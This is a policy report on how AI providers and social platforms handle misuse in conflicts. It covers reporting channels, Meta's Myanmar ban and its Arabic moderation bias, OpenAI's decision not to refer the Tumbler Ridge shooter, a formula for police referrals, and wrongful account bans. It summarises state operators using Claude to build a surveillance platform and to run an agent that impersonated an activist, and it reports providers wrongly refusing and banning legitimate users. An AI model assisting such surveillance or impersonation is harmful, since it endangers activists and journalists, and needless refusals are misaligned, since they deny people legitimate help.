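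In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees how Microsoft had checked the allegations. It examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. It found that the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He mentioned no technical barrier that kept Microsoft from looking at the files.

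An AI provider is in a similar position with customers whose requests it doesn't keep. It can't reread the requests, but it still has billing records, usage volumes and the list of services each customer used. Those may be enough to test a specific allegation, but they would rarely raise suspicion alone. A large storage bill doesn't reveal whose phone calls are in the files. The people whose calls the unit recorded couldn't have reported it to Microsoft either, because they had no way of knowing where the recordings were. It took journalists with well-placed sources to bring the matter to light. After the cut-off, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups pressed the company further in a private letter that they made public in October, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

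### From a published post back to a prompt

Someone who reports a Facebook post can send a link to it, but people who write to an AI provider can report only the results, such as a website, a forged letter, a fake persona or a person in danger, and sometimes the names of the people responsible. They often can't tell whether anyone used AI, let alone which company's. A reporting form that requires the offending prompt, or proof that a particular model wrote the text, would exclude almost everyone with something to report.

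The provider has to connect the tip to an account itself. If it has kept the model's answers, it can search them for the published text. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output word for word. This fails if someone has rewritten or translated the text, or if the provider kept no record. In those cases it can still look for accounts connected with the website, people or place named in the tip.

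Slow responses to warnings matter more for an AI provider than for a platform, because a post stays up until someone deletes it, while a provider may delete its own evidence on a schedule. For example, someone might use a model to write a call for a lynching and publish it the same day, when the provider deletes requests after 30 days. If the warning moved as slowly as it did in Haiti, the partner would report the post on day 11 and the provider would act on day 19, leaving 11 days before the request was deleted. If the provider took as long as the reply to Internews did, the records would have been gone for months.

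### An intake channel that could work

An AI provider would probably get far fewer reports than Meta does, because few people know that a model was involved in something they saw. It could therefore read every one. It should ask for the text, site or account, the date, who is in danger, and what the words mean locally. It should act on an incomplete report and ask for the rest later.

People should be able to report misuse in their own language, and the provider should start with the languages of the groups it judges most at risk. Software can translate a report well enough to decide how urgent it is, but a speaker of the language should read it before anyone dismisses it, in case the translation missed a coded threat like "go kiss him".

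Reporting can be dangerous. A Central African journalist who had worked on the Russian campaign, and later exposed it, went into hiding and decided he had to leave the country, according to Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. After partners told Meta that email wasn't safe in some countries, it built a reporting tool inside its app, but people had to use their personal accounts. One of the groups that had asked for the tool told Internews that Meta consulted them only when it had a working prototype, and that they barely used the tool. A provider should ask people at risk what they already use, which will often be an encrypted messaging app, and accept anonymous tips. Partners also worried that Meta's staff who deal with governments might see who had complained about those governments, so providers should not give such staff access to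 the names of people who send reports.

The provider also has to protect itself from false reports. The Chinese operator who was recruiting informants in Syria planned mass reporting against Uyghur journalists abroad. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates built a front organisation by copying a real Swiss one. Staff should confirm a group's identity through contact details they found independently. They should investigate when they receive a tip, but never ban anyone on the basis of a tip alone.

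Each report needs one named person responsible for it, with a deputy for holidays and a handover when either leaves. Without this, the Internews review shows, a partner's access could depend on whether a friendly employee kept their job. The responsible person's first task is to find and preserve any related records before they are deleted. When a life may be at risk, a 24-hour deadline for that step and for a first human reply is ambitious but realistic, since Meta managed 24 to 72 hours in Ukraine. The case then passes to whoever decides what to do about it.

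The provider should then tell the reporter whether it found anything and whether more information would help. Privacy law may prevent a company from describing what it did to another user, and Meta gave this as a reason for sharing little. Internews replied that average response times don't reveal anyone's data. A provider could publish response times from the start, including the median and the slowest cases, and tell each group the results of its own reports.

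Payment is the hardest part to get right. Meta didn't pay partners for reporting, and Internews pointed out that American and European aid budgets were in effect covering the work. Since 2021 Meta has given grants to roughly half its partners in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, but it says these aren't payment for a service, and none of the 24 groups in the review had received one. Some wanted to be paid, while others feared that taking Meta's money would make it harder to criticise the company. Partners also risk becoming dependent on a company's money. Meta was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center until it began to withdraw from its fact-checking programme in January 2025 (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*).

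A fixed annual fee would avoid some of these problems. Paying for each report would reward volume, and paying only for accepted reports would discourage people from raising doubtful cases, such as threats in code words that nobody at the company knows yet. Several providers could pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no group depends on the company it is reporting to. The contract should include a long notice period, and groups that prefer to take no money should get the same access and deadlines.

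## Who decides, how fast, and whom to tell

Once a warning reaches the right employee, someone still has to decide what to do about it. The employee may need to escalate it to someone with the authority to ban a general, and the company may also have to consider a referral to the police or another outside body. Facebook took about a year to ban the commander of Myanmar's army. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to call the police about a user who later killed eight people, and more than 30 lawsuits have followed.

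### Banning Myanmar's generals

Most of the evidence against Senior General Min Aung Hlaing was old by August 2018, including his own post about the "unfinished job", but the outside pressure that month was new. Reuters identified more than 1,000 posts calling for attacks on Muslims, and Facebook admitted the same day that it hadn't been proactive enough, according to Fortune (2018). The United States imposed sanctions on four officers and two army units that were also on Facebook's ban list, according to The Quint. Then the UN fact-finding mission published its findings against the generals. Myanmar Times' *Facebook bans Burmese military* (2018) notes that the ban coincided with this report and that Facebook had never before blocked members of any country's military.

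Facebook (2018) didn't say in its announcement who made the decision. The chief executive and the chief operating officer probably did, since BSR found that the company's most difficult cases went to them. A ban on the head of an army belongs at that level. But two people running a service with over 2 billion users can look at very few such cases, and it seems to have taken journalists, sanctions and a UN report to get this one decided.

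Facebook justified banning the 20 people and organisations by citing the UN mission's evidence of serious abuses. Relying on the UN made sense there, because a social media company can't investigate massacres itself, but it meant Facebook acted on the UN's timetable. Facebook had less excuse for waiting to remove the army's covert pages. Of the 70 Facebook accounts and pages it removed that day, only 12 belonged to the banned people and organisations. The other 58 were part of the covert network, and Facebook removed them for hiding who ran them. It had found their links to the army in its own investigation, so it didn't need a UN report to act.

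The August removals also left much of the network in place. Facebook took down 13 more pages in October, with help from The New York Times, and another 425 in December, though some of these pages may have been created after August. Almost 12 million people followed what Facebook removed in August, the largest audience of the three rounds, compared with about 2.5 million for the December pages.

BSR called the ban a bold move and warned that the army might retaliate against Facebook and its partners, which would limit what the company could do inside Myanmar. People there were divided about the decision. The army did block Facebook in February 2021, days after seizing power in a coup, but protesters were organising on the site by then, which is enough to explain the block. A company planning a ban like this should warn its local partners beforehand, because they can't leave the country as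 easily.

### Meta's crisis arrangements

During the May 2021 war in Israel and Gaza, Facebook set up a special operations centre, a temporary team that worked around the clock and included native Arabic and Hebrew speakers. It set up similar centres after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Such a centre shortens the escalation process within the company because people who understand the posts work in the same team as people who can change the rules or adjust the software.

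In 2022 Meta also adopted a crisis protocol, after its Oversight Board criticised it for having no clear policy for crises. Staff assess a situation against set criteria before designating it a crisis, as they did with eastern Congo in 2025, and then choose emergency measures from a prepared list.

Emergency measures are easier to start than to stop. After the October 2023 attack, Meta lowered the score thresholds at which its software removed posts automatically. The Oversight Board found that this made Meta more likely to remove permitted posts about the war, and that Meta still hadn't restored the old thresholds by 11 December, two months later. An emergency measure should expire on a fixed date unless a named person renews it and writes down why.

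An AI provider could prepare a similar list. Designating a crisis might let it keep flagged conversations for longer, put a regional analyst on call at night and send more conflict-related requests to human reviewers. The provider should be slower to widen automatic blocking, which would also affect aid workers and journalists. It may see preparations for violence before the violence reaches the news, so its own findings should be able to trigger the designation.

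### The account OpenAI didn't report

The fullest public record of an AI provider's decision about whether to refer a user to the police concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canada is not a conflict region and its police answer to independent courts, so a conclusion about what to tell them may be wrong for the police of a state that persecutes its minorities. The case is still useful for learning how a company makes such a decision and whether it revisits it.

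According to the police, an 18-year-old shot her mother and half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself.

OpenAI had reviewed her use of ChatGPT eight months before. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported that account to the police.

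O'Leary doesn't mention any disagreement inside OpenAI. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, about a dozen employees debated the case. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has said that it reports only imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. For example, officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person, according to a company statement quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson.

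The Standard gives OpenAI's test as a "credible or imminent" plan, while O'Leary writes "credible and imminent". Somebody can seriously intend to attack a school without having chosen a day. That plan is credible but not imminent, so it meets only the first version of the test. OpenAI seems to have applied the second, stricter version.

The ban also left OpenAI unable to see what the user did next, because the company relied on spotting her if she came back and failed to do so. The police knew about her mental health crises and about firearms in the home, which OpenAI did not, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. A referral would have let the police combine that information with what OpenAI knew, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

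### New criteria, lawsuits and a bill

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria can be met even if a user never mentions a target, a method or a date. Under them, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

If the criteria changed before the attack, as the wording suggests, OpenAI could have caught the case by reviewing people it had already banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't say whether it did. A company that loosens its criteria should review its recent closed cases, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

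OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of its automated thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that these changes are voluntary, because no Canadian law requires AI companies to report threats.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and thirty people who were at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their main new allegation, that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the public relations and politics team overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false.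 He said that the investigators and lawyers report to him, that the head of that team took no part, and that public relations played no role. At least one plaintiff makes part of the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

British Columbia sued three weeks later. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Its attorney general says the company has refused to hand over the chat history, Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Without those conversations, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applied its own standard reasonably.

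Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June. Under the bill, a chatbot would have to interrupt any user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). This could help a user in distress, but it wouldn't warn anyone in danger from that user, and the bill doesn't require companies to tell the police. British Columbia had asked for such a rule, but the federal minister told the province that the government preferred guidelines, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*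 (2026).

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). CIGI expects that a legal duty would push companies to report whenever they were unsure, and that the police would struggle with the volume. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. Parliament could address Marple's concern without overwhelming the police by requiring companies to publish their referral criteria and how many referrals they make. The bill would partly do this by requiring chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms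 and AI chatbots*.

### When to refer

A short calculation can replace "credible and imminent". Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of a referral if it is, and H the harm of a referral if it isn't. Referring the case has an expected benefit of *p* × B and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × H, so the expected benefit is larger whenever *p* is greater than H/(B + H).

Suppose B is 19 and C is 1, so a justified referral does 19 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. In 100 cases at that probability, the five justified referrals do 95 units of good, which equals the harm done by the 95 mistaken ones. If C is 10 because the police may persecute the person, the threshold rises to 10/29, or about 34%.

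| Who receives the referral | B | C | Refer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police who investigate fairly | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| The same police, if they could prevent only one attack in three | 6.3 | 1 | 14% |
| Police who may persecute the person | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| Police who would probably torture the person | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| Police who are themselves behind the harm | 0 | Any | Never |

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure them precisely, but the formula shows which facts matter. Changing the recipient can move the threshold from 5% to 84% even when the user's words stay the same. Imminence isn't in the formula. It matters only because a provider with time can wait for better evidence, though a provider that has just banned the account will probably get none.

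A 5% threshold also means that up to 19 in 20 referrals will concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. In the formula's terms, CIGI's objection is that B falls for every case if the police receive so many referrals that they stop reading them properly.

The rule also changes how to treat disagreement among reviewers. If three of 12 reviewers put the danger in a conversation at 30% and the other nine put it at 1%, a majority vote would close the case. But the average estimate is about 8%, which is enough to refer the case to police who investigate fairly.

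C should include harm to the user, to others and to police work, but not embarrassment to the company. So people responsible for the company's image or for sales to governments shouldn't take part in the decision. Whichever side is right about what happened at OpenAI, a provider can remove the doubt by naming its decision-makers in advance. When a life may be at risk, they should have 24 hours to decide. If nobody has overruled the investigators in writing by then, their recommendation should take effect.

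### When a state is the suspect

When the user's own government is behind the misuse, the provider needs to tell someone other than that government. Anthropic linked one such user, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This user borrowed a Sudanese human rights organisation's name for two UN speeches, and the instructions for both kept out any mention of the UAE. The same user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, compiled files on members of the European Parliament and journalists, and gathered material against UN special rapporteurs (independent experts) who had criticised the UAE.

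Anthropic banned the account, built detection for similar activity and shared indicators with other companies. It couldn't confirm that the testimony reached the UN Human Rights Council, and it doesn't say whether it warned the Council, the Sudanese organisation or the people in the files. Its public report came out in September, after the session the user had prepared the speeches for.

Telling the UAE's police would have been pointless, and Sudan's government is a party to the war. The Sudanese organisation was the obvious place to start, because it could have said at once whether it knew the two speakers, and a mistaken warning would have done it little harm. A mistaken warning to the Council could have discredited genuine witnesses, so any warning to the Council should have waited for the organisation's answer. If "high confidence" means at least 80%, the formula supports a warning unless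 a mistake would do more than four times as much harm as a correct warning would do good.

In Mali, where the army has been fighting armed groups for more than a decade, banning the user achieved much less. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and write a dossier on any phone number. The consultant designed it to bypass the court order that Malian law requires for some of these records. The platform runs on the agency's own machines with other AI models, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but did not shut the platform down.

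That makes the choice of whom to tell more important than the ban. The intelligence service was the customer. A Malian judge would have legal grounds to act, but bringing the case would be dangerous, as Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. The phone companies may already know, or may be unable to refuse. Nobody can privately notify the users of 25 million SIM cards, so publication is the only way to reach them, and Anthropic did publish what the platform does. An activist who reads the report learns that changing SIM cards does not protect them from voice recognition. A short warning in French and Bambara, passed on by groups they trust, would reach more of the people at risk.

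### Telling the people targeted

Apple and Google already warn customers they believe state hackers have targeted. They have those customers' contact details, whereas an AI provider often has only a name in somebody else's prompt. Finding that person may require help from a local organisation, which then learns about the case too.

Sometimes a provider could do a lot of good by notifying one person. Anthropic found that an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had impersonated an activist on Telegram. An AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. Anthropic doesn't say whether it told the activist, who could then have warned his contacts the same day.

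The operation also built files on dozens of people inside Iran, and warning them directly would be more dangerous. If the police searched a phone and found a message saying that an exiled opposition group was interested in its owner, they could arrest the owner because of it. The ten Chinese citizens whom a police academy user named for "control" face the same risk, because the police may read their messages. In both cases the provider should send warnings through a rights group outside the country that already knows how to reach people safely, and accept that some people will never receive one.

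The organisers of the pro-democracy march in Vancouver are much easier to warn. A Chinese state security bureau had asked Claude for the march's route, and the bureau controls neither the organisers nor the Canadian police. A provider with the kind of direct police contact that OpenAI promised Canada could pass on a warning within hours. In this case the right government to tell is Canada's, because the targets live there, even though the user works in China.

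A warning should give the date, what the operator was trying to do, what the operator seems to know and where to get help. Attackers imitate security warnings, so the warning shouldn't contain a link, and the recipient should be able to confirm it through the provider's public website. If the police ask the provider to wait, it should agree to a short delay with a fixed end.

### Choosing a recipient

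| Recipient | What it can do | Main danger | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government where the user lives | Question or arrest the user | Persecution, or a tip-off to the culprit | The police are independent and a life may be at risk |
| Government where the targets live | Protect people and events | Misuse of information about refugees | A foreign state is behind the threat |
| UN bodies | Collect evidence and put it on record | Slow, and can't protect anyone that day | Mass violence, or abuse of the UN's own procedures |
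| Courts | Order disclosure, award damages, convict | Take years, and may not be independent | The provider has preserved the evidence |
| People targeted | Change their plans, warn others | The warning may expose them | A safe way to reach them exists |
| Other companies | Close linked accounts | May ban innocent people on the same evidence | The operator uses several services |

A provider will often need to notify more than one recipient, and should decide separately how certain it must be before notifying each. Sharing a web domain with another company requires far less certainty than giving a person's name to the police.

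The UN and the courts need companies to preserve evidence so that it is available on request. In 2018, BSR advised Facebook to help create a system for preserving removed content and to give evidence to any international body set up to investigate crimes in Myanmar. Facebook preserved data on the accounts it banned that August. But in August 2020, the head of the UN's Myanmar investigators publicly complained that the company had still released nothing. Facebook gave the investigators a first set of data later that month, Reuters reported.

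Bill C-34 would make social media services keep removed incitement for a year. That would have been too short for Myanmar, and an AI provider's records may last only 30 days. The employee who escalates a case involving possible mass violence should therefore be able to order the records preserved without anyone else's approval, before a decision on a ban or a referral.

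## Acting against the wrong people

A mistaken referral can send the police after an innocent person. Much more often, a company deletes a permitted post, refuses a legitimate request or closes the account of someone who did nothing wrong. In a conflict, that person may be recording the violence. A company with poor coverage of a language misses threats, and it also punishes more people for harmless posts because it can't tell what the posts mean.

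### What BSR found in Arabic and Hebrew

The best-studied case is Meta's handling of the May 2021 war between Israel and Hamas. That September, the Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR carried it out between September 2021 and April 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by their decisions, reviewed individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed Meta's internal data on cases from Israel and Palestine in both languages.

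Meta had no estimate of how common violations were in Israel and Palestine, only for whole markets such as the Arabic-speaking one. BSR therefore couldn't work out how many posts Meta should have removed in Arabic or Hebrew. It also considered the data too weak to publish, so its report gives conclusions without the supporting numbers.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. That difference alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knew whether the two groups broke the rules equally often. But BSR traced much of it to causes unrelated to users' behaviour. Meta could detect hostile speech automatically in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and its policy on dangerous organisations, which partly follows American law, affected Arabic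 speakers more.

In Hebrew, Meta's main error was leaving violations up. It had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the war. But Meta also removed Israelis' posts by mistake and left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than some others. The classifiers were trained on the decisions of human reviewers, many of whom may not have understood the dialect. If a reviewer mistakes a Palestinian expression for a threat, a classifier trained on that decision can repeat the mistake in thousands of posts. Meta was also not reliably sending posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, and on peak days cases rose to as much as ten times their usual number.

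A wrongly removed post could also bring a strike, a mark against the account that can limit what its owner may do and how many people see their posts. Meta gave longer restrictions for breaches of its dangerous organisations policy than for incitement to violence. A Palestinian whom Meta wrongly accused of praising Hamas could therefore be restricted for longer than someone who had incited violence. Meta cancelled the strike if the user appealed successfully, but left it in place if they never appealed. It also didn't tell users when it had moved their posts lower in other people's feeds.

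### Lists of banned organisations

American law forbids giving "material support" to groups that the US government designates as foreign terrorist organisations. BSR found that such lists around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas was on the American list and governed Gaza. Meta's policy made no exception for praising a banned group's work in government, so someone in Gaza could break the rule by praising the local authorities for reopening a clinic, while an Israeli could praise their own government for the same thing without breaking it.

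The lists also led Meta to hide a hashtag by mistake. An employee of a Meta contractor was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The hashtag then disappeared from search results while people were using it to discuss events at the al-Aqsa mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. The change didn't need approval from anyone who knew enough to catch the mistake.

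BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff meant to harm Palestinians. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that apparently neutral rules and systems affected people differently. Dozens of organisations, including the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, rejected part of that conclusion in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch. They had been telling Meta about the problem for years, and argued that without proper action "the unintentional became intentional". They also thought BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. According to the statement, the government's cyber unit sent Meta tens of thousands of removal requests a year, and Meta had historically complied with about 90% of them.

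BSR's finding about motive may still be right, because a company can know about a harm and fail to stop it without wanting it. But the finding matters little for what Meta owed its users. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should deal with the harm it causes whatever its motives, and after years of complaints Meta couldn't claim to be surprised. The 90% compliance rate for government requests is harder to interpret. It could mean that Meta complied too readily, or that most of the posts broke its rules. Outsiders would need to see the requests, or at least a sample, to tell.

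### Meta's answer to the 21 recommendations

Meta (2022) accepted ten of BSR's recommendations, accepted four in part, promised to study six and declined one. It said it had launched a Hebrew classifier, and warned that classifiers for less widely spoken languages are harder to keep accurate because they need so much training data. It gave no accuracy figures. It had also begun requiring its own expert staff to approve additions to keyword blocklists, which should prevent a repeat of the #AlAqsa mistake.

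In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. But "complete" includes partial implementation, and four of the 16 were things Meta had done before the review. The table shows some of the recommendations that matter most for wrongful enforcement.

| BSR's recommendation | Meta's answer in 2022 | Position in December 2025 |
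|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Would study it | Launched in November 2024 |
| Tell users how their post broke a rule | Accepted in part | Dropped in favour of other priorities |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Would study it | Dropped for lack of resources |
| Publish the number of government requests about legal content | Accepted | Still in progress |
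| Store removed content that victims may need as evidence | Would study it | Closed by mid-2024, outcome not given |

The new system for Arabic dialects probably matters most. It gives priority to reviewers likely to understand the dialect and can adjust when demand rises. But it arrived three and a half years after the war BSR studied, and more than a year into the next war in Gaza. Meta expects it to reduce errors but hasn't published any measurements. Knowing the dialect may not be enough, either. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the conflict, recommends adjusting automated moderation with feedback from different communities in close to real time, because conflicts change quickly.

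### Records of killings in Nigeria

Wrongful removals do the most damage when the post is evidence. In 2023 Sena Kojah, a researcher from one of Nigeria's ethnic minorities, interviewed nine journalists, activists, politicians and lawyers from such minorities about using social media to document attacks. *The Burden of Bearing Witness* (Kojah, Thach and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to some of the interviewees' posts.

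Facebook suspended Reuben, a community leader in Southern Kaduna, for nudity after he posted photographs of people in a camp for those who had fled attacks. People often arrive having lost everything, including their clothes, and Kojah thinks the software reacted to children who weren't fully dressed. Alheri, who organises aid in the same area, got a nudity warning for posting a picture of a wounded man in hospital wearing only boxer shorts. She now covers injuries with a smiley emoji before posting. This protects her account but makes the pictures weaker evidence of what the attackers did, and counts of wrongful removals won't include this self-censorship.

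Makut, a local politician, had the opposite problem on X. After a senator was killed at a mass burial, people replied in Hausa to Makut's post, welcoming the death and hoping for more. The comments stayed up. Makut believes people write such comments in Hausa, which about 88 million people speak, because they expect X to miss them. A community can therefore have its own photographs removed while threats against it remain online.

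Nine interviews can't show how common such removals are, and users can usually only guess why a platform acted. In a separate case study in the paper, a Venezuelan student whose posts about his government disappeared suspected that officials had reported them, but thought his mother, who feared for his safety, might have done so instead. Still, in any war, some photographs of the wounded will fall under nudity rules. A platform can prepare by sending such pictures to a reviewer who knows about the fighting, and by putting graphic ones behind a warning instead of deleting them.

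### People who resemble misusers

AI providers face the same problem before anything is published. A journalist who receives a threat in Tigrinya may paste it into a chatbot to have it translated and ask how serious it is, so the request contains the threat word for word. A lawyer may upload hundreds of witness statements about a massacre and ask the model to list the suspected killers and where each was seen. That list would look much like the files that Iranian security units compiled on their targets. An aid worker who finds an unexploded shell near a school may ask what type it is, how it goes off and how far the fragments would fly.

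These people usually differ from misusers in what they will do with the answer. A monitor that reads the request and answer together is more likely to detect this difference than one that looks for alarming words, because an English translation of a threat differs from a polished threat ready to post. Sometimes the model can also help with only the safe part of a request, for example by giving the aid worker a safe distance for the children but not instructions for triggering the shell.

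A user's stated profession is weaker evidence, because misusers lie. The user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates worked under the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. A provider could verify organisations in advance and note this on their accounts, but small local groups may not have the necessary documents, and a list of human rights defenders would be dangerous if it leaked. Reviewers who see the note should look more carefully before acting, but the account should still be subject to checks.

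People can also be banned merely for their association with a misuser. In May 2021 WhatsApp disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics when it acted against groups run by designated terrorist organisations. It restored the accounts once it learned of the mistake. AI providers look for linked accounts through shared internet connections and payment cards, so they could make a similar mistake in a town where a newsroom and a propagandist share the only working connection.

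Outsiders will find these mistakes harder to notice on an AI service. Palestinians could compare what had happened to their posts because the posts had been public, and 7amleh spent years collecting cases. Someone whose chatbot refuses to translate a threat sees only that refusal, and may assume the tool is bad at Arabic.

### What is known about providers' mistakes

Providers have published very little about wrongful refusals or bans in conflict regions. Open guard models raise false alarms in Arabic, but these can't show how often the providers' own systems make such mistakes.

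Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. The figures for late 2024 are in Anthropic (2025), and those for the following six months are in a later update, Anthropic (2025). The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign that quotes the company's page, and the latest are from Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
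|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Some of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts, since the 2026 page mentions breaches of its regional restrictions among the reasons for action, while the 2025 pages mention only its usage policy.

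An overturned ban is usually a mistake that the company has accepted. If the people who didn't appeal had been as likely to win as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because fraudsters who register accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. But the 42,000 overturned bans may undercount the mistakes, since some people will have given up or had a good appeal refused. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by country, language or reason, so readers can't tell whether Arabic speakers, for example, lose accounts by mistake more often than English speakers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's law.

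OpenAI's best-documented mistake was a technical fault that suspended some accounts on 5 June 2026. OpenAI restored them and emailed their owners within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the company's notices. But in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an American living in the Baltics describes appealing at once, while the United States was asleep, and getting an automatic refusal. By this account, support then said it couldn't override a refused appeal, although people who hadn't appealed got their accounts back. rvarella made similar complaints in *Account Deactivated*, and OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the fault and asked for a ticket. Both accounts are forum complaints, and OpenAI's side of each case isn't public.

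Meta made the reverse mistake in 2021, when people who didn't appeal kept their false strikes. A company that discovers a fault should find everyone it affected and undo the damage, whether or not they appealed.

More complaints followed in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). One user lost a $200-a-month account without warning or email, despite belonging to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity work. The user suspected that connecting through several countries had caused it. Another learned that their account was linked to one OpenAI had closed earlier. They denied having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI refused the appeal in about an hour. Others lost notes and diaries. OpenAI directed people to the link in the ban email or to a web form. When the article appeared, it hadn't explained the bans or said how many people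 they affected.

None of these users was working on a conflict, as far as the complaints show. But a reporter in a war zone may well switch internet connections often, share equipment and keep months of notes in one account.

### Blocking whole countries

A country block excludes people regardless of what they have done. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Afghanistan. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the general reason for the restrictions. It focuses mostly on China, whose government can compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services. The argument about China is weaker for a fact-checker in Goma, in eastern Congo.

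Blocks also fail to keep out some of the people they should. The Russian-speaking operator who wrote propaganda for Radio Lengo Songo used Claude in Bangui, the Central African capital. The network of false news sites that covered Congo's war worked through an agency in France, where Claude is available. A Congolese journalist who followed the rules couldn't use Claude to examine those sites.

The effects also reach people outside the blocked countries. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in. Errors can continue after they return home, and using a payment method from an unsupported country leads to a block, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Aid workers and foreign correspondents travel to unsupported countries. A refugee whose only bank card comes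 from home may also be blocked.

Governments can also exclude users at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models after the Trump administration banned all non-US users from them, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026).

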